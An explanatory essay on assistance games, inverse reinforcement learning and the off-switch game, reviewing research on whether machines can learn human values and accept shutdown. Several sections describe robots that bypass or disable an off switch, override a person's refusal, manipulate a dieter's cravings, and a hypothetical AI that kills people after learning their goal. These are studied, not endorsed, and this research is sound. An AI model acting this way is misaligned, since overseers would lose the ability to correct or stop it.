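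If the person ignored the robot, she would compare values of 2θ for two clips, 1 for one of each and 2(1 − θ) for two staples. She would make two clips if θ were above 1/2, two staples if it were below, and one of each only if it were exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this behaviour infers from two clips that θ is between 1/2 and 1. It does best by acting on the average of the values it still thinks possible, here 3/4. Making 90 clips is then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes clips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, rather than 90 clips, which are worth 45.

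A person who anticipates these responses has a different choice to make:

| Person makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clips | 90 clips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

The person should signal "clips" when 92θ is more than 51, that is, when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Similarly, she should signal "staples" when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). In between, she should make one of each. If θ is 0.49, for instance, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth only 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total of 46.92, while one of each leads to a total of 51. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

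The robot's responses stay the same once it knows that she plays this way. When she makes two clips, it now infers that θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777, so it still makes 90 clips. Each player is therefore doing the best they can given what the other does.

The gain is large for some people but small on average. Across all values of θ, the person who ignores the robot averages a total of 69, and the one who teaches it averages about 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise the average only to 69.28. The example proves that choosing the action that would be best without the robot can be the wrong way to teach it, though how much this matters depends on the task.

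Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for larger effects in a simulated grid, where a person steers a robot for half the time and the robot then acts alone from a random position. The person's "expert" path heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. Their "instructive" path gives up some reward to resemble what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with those preferences. In one case, it visits both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and acted better after instructive paths than after expert ones.

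These people were simulated and knew which learning algorithm the robot used. The robot learned best when it expected the person to be moderately noisy. It learned nothing if it assumed the person acted at random, and if it assumed the person acted perfectly, too many different reward functions predicted the same path for the robot to tell them apart.

### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a person can teach a machine her goal with one action and without giving anything up. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. She wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

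Suppose the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and at first gives the low shape a probability *b*. The person puts a block at the side. If she wanted the low shape, this was her only good move. If she wanted the tall one, either move was good, so the robot expects this one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

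With *b* = 0.2, this is 1/3. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape. So whenever *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't get it, however rational the robot assumes she is.

The remedy is for the robot to consider what the person would do if she anticipated its inference:

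1. The robot imagines a simpler robot that makes the inference above and sometimes picks the worse move.
2. A person who expects that simpler robot and wants the tall shape will put her block on top, since this leaves no doubt about her goal. If she wants the low shape, she does best to put it at the side.
3. So the real robot interprets "side" as the low shape and "top" as the tall one.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has at least one signal that it shares with no other goal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The calculation is then about as easy as planning with a known goal. They call the resulting robot "corrigible", meaning that the person can steer it to any of the goals whatever it believed at first, which is a narrower property than accepting shutdown.

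Both conditions are hard to meet. The paperclip game meets neither, because it has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to make a small sacrifice to be understood. The proof also takes the limit in which the person is perfectly rational. When *b* is below 1/3, the amount she gains by choosing the right signal shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes less error-prone, so she must notice ever smaller differences.

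A robot that expects signals can do harm if the person isn't sending any. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and correct, and the person picks at random among the moves that would be good if she were alone. The ordinary robot builds the wrong shape whenever she wants the low one, which is 20% of the time. The robot that expects signals gets every low shape right but builds the wrong shape for half of the people who want the tall one, so it is wrong 40% of the time. If she does signal, it is never wrong, while the ordinary robot still fails 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that their robot gives the person more control over the result in any case, which is true but helps only someone who knows how to use that control.

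### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. An assistant tries to help a person build a particular house without seeing the plan. The world is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types (including air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. They have over 20,000 possible actions, far too few for each goal to have its own signal, so the assistant has to learn the goal gradually. It can still do some useful work, such as digging a foundation, before it knows much about the house.

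Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a fixed program that imitated human players. The assistant could easily build a house when it was given the plan. Without the plan, most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from placing blocks first.

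The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the score, but an assistant helping a person build something isn't given how the person will act or which blocks are right. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, and uses those predictions in its search. The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

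The assistant also needs a realistic model of people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight such models. Programs that only maximised reward built far too fast, finishing 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Pure imitators were too slow, finishing about 41% in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. A mixture of imitation and planning finished 75% in ten minutes and predicted people's actions fairly well, so the researchers used it for the main comparison.

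| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
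| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested the assistants with real people, who each built the same house several times under different conditions. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by copying and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and a player broke one extra block, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which follows from treating the player's action as evidence about the plan.

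The results show that a machine can act well under uncertainty about a very large number of goals. They are weaker evidence about learning human values, because each participant had an exact blueprint and the assistant had trained on other houses from the same collection. The simulated person also followed a fixed policy that did not adapt to what the assistant learned, so training treated her as part of the environment, much as Fern's model did. The copying assistant was also a weak comparison, because it had only a handful of sessions with a human assistant to learn from.

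Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, instead of with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain less by fooling the user because the judge knows the task. But the judge's verdict would itself be a proxy, and the assistant might learn to fool the judge.

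### Russell's three principles

Russell, who worked on both inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, turned the approach into a general programme for AI. His target is what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

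1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Each principle corresponds to a part of the assistance game: the shared reward function, the robot's initial uncertainty about θ, and its observation of the person's actions. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) includes an earlier version, taken from a 2016 article by Russell, that uses the word "values" instead of preferences. It also says that the machine should have no innate desire to protect itself and might never become completely certain. Removing the innate desire does not answer Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot had no innate desire to survive either. Russell's answer relies on the machine's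 uncertainty, which can give it a reason to let people switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped for "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Russell now puts less weight on reaching that point. In early October 2026, he spoke to The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, about OpenAI's decision to drop a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had behaved deceptively in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said he first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regrets it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run, and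 called for compulsory government certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft.

This is consistent with his principles, despite the headline. The robot in the paperclip game never learns θ, only which of three ranges it is in, yet it does almost as well as one given the exact value. It does this well only because the person's true preferences are among those it considers possible. If she mainly wants to save steel, no value of θ describes her, and since each of her three moves makes two items, she has no way to tell the robot to make fewer.

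## Whether values can be read off behaviour

A robot in an assistance game learns what a person wants by observing her actions, so it needs an assumption about how her wants lead to those actions. The usual assumption is that she mostly picks what is best for her. But people often act against their own values. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He also describes a test in which children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five. An observer who assumed that they were picking what was best for them would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

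People also act on false beliefs. Soares imagines a machine whose operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe and spend the savings on the operator. The operator might then seem more pleased than if the friend really were safe. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's behaviour does not fully reveal its beliefs about the world either.

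These examples show that behaviour can mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out a person's mistakes and correct for them, however long the observer watches.

### The dieter and the cake

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases and errors. The observer already knows her policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

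Any reward function at all can belong to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always outputs π. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

1. **She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.** In every situation, R gives 1 to the action she takes and 0 to any other. The planner picks the action with the highest reward.
2. **She has no preferences.** R is 0 everywhere, and the planner follows π as a fixed rule.
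3. **She is perfectly anti-rational.** R gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to any other. The planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Suppose a woman on a diet eats a slice of cake. Most people would say that she wanted to refuse it but gave in. A simple model of this gives eating a reward of 0.3 and refusing a reward of 0.5, with a planner that doubles the reward of anything tempting. Eating then counts as 0.6, so she eats. Another explanation of the same behaviour reverses the signs of the rewards and has the planner pick the lowest number instead of the highest.

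| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower |
| Weak-willed | 0.3 | 0.5 | Doubles the reward for eating, takes the higher |
| Weak-willed, reversed | −0.3 | −0.5 | Doubles the reward for eating, takes the lower |

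All five pairs predict that she eats the cake. A machine acting on the first would bring her more. A machine acting on the third would take the cake away, and if she chose salad another evening, it would take that away too. Watching her in other restaurants can't show which pair is right, because the observer can build each pair from her whole policy, so that it fits everything she would ever do.

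Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. They also show how the ambiguity can encourage manipulation. For example, suppose leaving the dieter alone scores 0.5 by her real values. The machine could instead give her a craving for something easy to supply, which scores 1 if the craving counts as what she really wants and 0.48 if it doesn't. If the machine gives the first possibility a probability of only 10%, manipulation has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.532. This is higher than 0.5, so the machine manipulates her.

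### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational dieter looks contrived, so one might expect this preference to exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) and find that it does not:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
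2. Another short program turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. So all three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. A short program can also reverse the signs in any pair, so the weak-willed dieter and her reverse are about equally simple.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to specify, among other things, why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible explanation takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the policy alone, and a degenerate one takes 100 more, then a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit makes the degenerate one 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable.

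This last part is a conjecture, since nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. If it is false, the shortest description of the dieter's policy might be one that uses her real values and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and the halving rule would make them less probable than the true pair. But a small difference in length can depend on the programming language used to measure it, so this would be an unreliable basis for deciding what someone wants.

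Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with no preferences remains among the simplest even if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as a person who follows a fixed rule in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

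### What remains unknown about a rational person

The dieter's values are ambiguous because the observer doesn't know her planner. Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. For example, the delivery robot's expert driver chose the road, but that choice was consistent with many different utilities for the ditch. Part of this remaining ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policies are better.

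Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what else remains when the person is *noisily rational*, meaning that she takes better actions more often. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is its total value, including its later consequences, and λ measures how noisy she is. Her choices reveal differences in Q, but Q combines the immediate reward with the value of the state she reaches next. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any value v(s) to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and her policy π:

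f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

The delivery robot has three states and two actions, so it has six expected rewards, one for each action in each state. A noisily rational driver's behaviour gives one independent number per state, which leaves three of the six undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general sets of states and actions.

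Further observation does help. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can usually recover the rewards up to a constant if he sees policies for the same rewards under two discount rates or in two sufficiently different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that what he learns from varied enough environments can carry over to new ones, even if some of the rewards remain unknown. Neither result helps with the dieter, because both assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

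### How small an error can spoil the inference

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model still let an observer infer a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one, or that ranks all policies in the same order. If the observer assumes that people are perfectly rational, neither result is guaranteed if the model is wrong in any way. If he assumes that people choose noisily, he recovers the full ranking even if he is wrong about how noisy the person is, and he recovers the best policies as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But none of the standard models guarantees either result if he is wrong about the person's discount rate or about how her actions change the world.

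In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would do only slight harm. In 2024, they proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it can do great harm. Their explanation uses three states, which can stand for a graduate's choices. She can take a job at once, worth 10, or travel for a year, worth 1.9, and then take the same job. Her discount rate is 0.91, so travelling first is worth 1.9 + 0.91 × 10 = 11, and she tends to travel.

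The observer knows that the immediate job is worth 10 and infers from how often she travels that travelling first is worth 11. But he thinks her discount rate is 0.9. Many pairs of rewards then fit, including these two:

| Inferred reward for travel | Inferred reward for the later job | Travelling first at 0.9 | Travelling first at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 9.1 = 11.1 |
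| 911 | −1,000 | 911 − 900 = 11 | 911 − 910 = 1 |

At her real discount rate, the second pair leads to the wrong choice, taking the job at once. An error of 0.001 instead of 0.01 could lead to the same wrong choice if the rewards were about ten times as large.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, as long as actions affect what happens next.

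The same is true of errors about the environment. Suppose someone walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right takes her straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell from her behaviour which one she has. But on a dry floor, where a step to the right always takes her straight right, the first function rewards the step and the second penalises it.

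These theorems concern worst cases, so a single bad example is enough to break the guarantee. The graduate's observer would avoid the error if he could correctly rule out rewards in the hundreds. He would also do no harm if he only wanted to repeat her choice in the same situation using his own discount rate, since both pairs recommend travel at 0.9. The theorems therefore matter more for a machine that must learn someone's values and apply them elsewhere than for one that only imitates that person.

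### What else the machine could use

Armstrong and Mindermann's own remedy is to give the machine *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which it could not learn from any amount of observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For the dieter, one might be that people don't really want what they regularly regret. The theorems don't rule out this remedy, because they apply only to observers without such assumptions. But someone has to choose the assumptions, and human judgement is not a consistent guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

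Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions would also help, because the theorem about planners covers only what she does. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants money and thinks her cards are better than Bob's, or because she wants to please Bob by losing and thinks his are better. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could read her decision procedure might see whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. He would still have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. Sotala points to research that separates "wanting" from "liking" in the brain. Evidence that the dieter wanted the cake but didn't much like it would be relevant to what she values, but only if we also assume that liking matters more than wanting.

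Asking her what she values doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour and her policy includes everything she would say. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", most people would take this as good evidence, but the perfectly rational pair gives a reward of 1 to eating the cake and another 1 to complaining about it afterwards. Her words are evidence about her values only if the machine assumes that she usually means what she says. This assumption is modest and probably good, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

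The most practical reply is that a machine needs only a good enough model of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred rewards and better models reduced them. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, though *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several such models assume that a person's policy never changes. The theorems show that a roughly correct model does not by itself guarantee that the inferred values are roughly correct. They do not refute the reply, because a method without a guarantee may still work well for most people most of the time.

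The assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they prefer but make random errors, is least reliable where they make the same mistake repeatedly. If a dieter who wants to avoid cake eats it at nine dinners out of ten, a machine that makes this assumption will infer that she prefers to eat it, and each further dinner at which she eats cake will make the machine more confident.

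## A machine that accepts being switched off because it is unsure

A machine that learns someone's values from her behaviour may learn the wrong ones, and then she needs to be able to stop it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The standard reason to doubt that this would be easy is Omohundro's example of a chess robot that would resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess. Russell makes the same point by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

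Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reply that stopping can serve a machine's goal. The machine's goal might be to give a person what she wants, without being sure what that is. If she then presses the switch, that is evidence that the machine's plan was bad for her.

### The three moves

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot has one plan, which is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative. She knows its value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both players are scored by what she gets. The robot moves first and has three options:

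- **Act.** It carries out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait.** It tells her the plan and leaves the switch working. She either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise, and the person always chooses what is better for her.

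| Robot's move | If the plan is worth +4 | If the plan is worth −5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the robot believes about U:

1. A rational person allows the plan if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. So waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger.
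2. This is never less than U, which is what acting yields, and never less than 0, which is what switching off yields.
3. So the expected value of waiting is at least as high as that of either other move.
4. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better. It beats acting when U is negative, and it beats switching off when U is positive.

Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan does better by waiting. The proof depends on a link between the plan's value and the person's decision. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield only 0.2, so the robot would act instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about its plan.

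But a confident robot gains little from waiting. If the plan has a 95% chance of being good, acting yields 3.55 on average and waiting yields 3.8. If interrupting the person reduces the payoff by more than 0.25, the robot will not ask her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if asking reduces the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise a robot for consulting them.

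### When the person makes mistakes

Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. In the first example, waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.4 × e × 5, or 2.4 − 4.4e. This is more than the 0.4 from acting as long as *e* is below about 45%. The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting yields | Waiting yields | The robot waits if *e* is below |
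|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 − 4.4e | 45% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.8 − 4.05e | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 − 4.01e | 1.2% |

Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues later found, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying every order.

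In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues let the person's error rate differ between good plans and bad ones. They treat an irrational person as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. Benavoli and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but with only two choices it just means she sometimes picks the worse one. The robot's decision depends on five numbers: how likely the plan is to be good, its average value if good and if bad, and how likely the person is to choose correctly in each case.

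The robot's choice depends heavily on which kind of mistake the person makes. Suppose the robot is 95% sure of its plan, so that acting without asking yields 3.8 − 0.25 = 3.55. If the person never stops a good plan but approves half of the bad ones, waiting yields 3.8 − 0.125 = 3.675, so the robot waits. If she catches every bad plan but stops 7% of the good ones, waiting yields 3.534, so the robot acts without asking. A confident robot will therefore defer to a careless supervisor but not to a slightly overcautious one, the reverse of what a safety engineer would choose.

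The five numbers are enough only if she is equally likely to err when much is at stake and when little is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of correction).

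Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of approving a plan rises as the plan's value rises. A correction is a decision she makes that goes against the robot's best guess. So waiting for her decision is attractive when the robot is unsure and her decisions track the plan's value, and unattractive when the robot has a strong opinion that she often overrules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Exaggerating its uncertainty does more harm when it has more plans to choose from. But leaving uncertainty out is worse. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. *The Veto Variable*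 conjectures that agents in practice usually treat their goals as settled, while acknowledging that rival views exist.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each ask a person to choose for them. When the agents are unsure whether their best moves depend on each other, in some cases one of them becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational, which is the opposite of the usual effect with a single agent.

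### When the machine knows something the person does not

So far the person has known exactly what the plan is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but still assume that she is perfectly rational and that the robot has exactly the same goal as she does. In their example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

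| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, she can't tell whether its code is old or modern. On version 1.0 the average value of running the code is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most they can achieve without talking, so the best robot for her bypasses the switch half the time.

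If the robot could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without any loss. When it can tell her only part of that, letting it say more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the robot one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person more information can also make the robot ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3.

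Nothing has gone wrong in these games by the model's standard, because the person gets more of what she wants. In practice, she would have trouble telling whether a robot bypassed the switch for her benefit or because it had misunderstood her, and she wants the switch mainly to stop a robot that has misunderstood her.

### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell in which a robot, Rob, may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. The expected value is 40 if Rob books at once and 40.5 if Rob asks her first. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

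This seems to conflict with the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse. Neth explains that a robot that defers to someone, unlike one that only learns from her, gives up the option of ignoring her answer. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading, and Rob may listen to Alice and then decide for itself. If she says no, the probability that she would dislike the hotel rises from 10% to about 84%. But Rob books it whatever she says, because it thinks she would gain 45 on average if she liked the hotel and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after a no.

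Rob may be right to ignore a refusal that could easily be a mistake, but only if its initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly, but Neth points out that specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. The stakes could also be higher than a hotel bill. For example, a robot might be confident enough to carry out a plan against climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

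Neth also doubts that every machine would value information. The theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible machine would allow for failures in its updating, and it can then be rational to refuse free information. These points show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often real machines would fail to defer. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible.

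### A machine that has learned all it can

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have a more basic objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*:

1. An unsure machine lets people switch it off because their decision is evidence about what they want.
2. It could get the same evidence in other ways, such as watching them and asking questions.
3. At some point, no further evidence is worth the cost of collecting it. The machine then acts on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, which works like a single fixed goal.
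4. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent shutdown.
5. A machine that foresees this has a reason to stay on now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

The earlier figures illustrate step 3. As learning raises the robot's confidence in its plan from 0.6 to 0.95 and then 0.99, the human error rate it tolerates falls from 45% to 6% and then 1.2%. For step 5, suppose the person errs 10% of the time, and waiting therefore yields 1.96 in the first example. If the robot could disable the switch, study her and then judge the plan with a 2% error rate, it would expect 2.31, minus the value lost in doing the study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

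The natural reply is that by then the machine should know what people want. In the example, the person also does better if the robot studies her (2.31 rather than 1.96). Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how this could fail. An AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. When they try to switch it off, it asks them what the colour is, learns that it is red, then kills them and makes red paperclips.

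Russell responded, in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, that such an AI must have started by assigning every other goal a probability of zero, which no competent designer would allow. He added that continuing to observe is itself a plan, so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine has a reason to let people veto it. He also argued that if the machine had a slightly wrong utility function that still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than on their own.

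Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now state to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to correct, but that machine still wouldn't accept correction. Astral Codex Ten sees the central question as whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

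The results on inferring values from behaviour suggest that a robot could become confident of a bad plan. A machine that misunderstands how the dieter makes choices becomes more confident of the wrong answer with every slice of cake she eats. Suppose a robot has become 95% sure that a bad plan is good, and it thinks the person errs 10% of the time. If she presses the switch, Bayes' rule still gives the plan a 68% chance of being good, and going ahead has an expected value of about 1.1. The robot would therefore override her in exactly the kind of case where she needs the switch. Russell's 99.9% would settle the matter only if the remaining error had small consequences. The delivery company's proxy left out only one thing, but pursuing that proxy could still lead to unlimited losses.

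So Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty does not protect against a machine whose way of learning is wrong. He also predicts that every rule people can now state would end up far from human values, but he offers no proof. Uncertainty may still be useful before the machine has learned much, when its makers are most likely to find mistakes in it.

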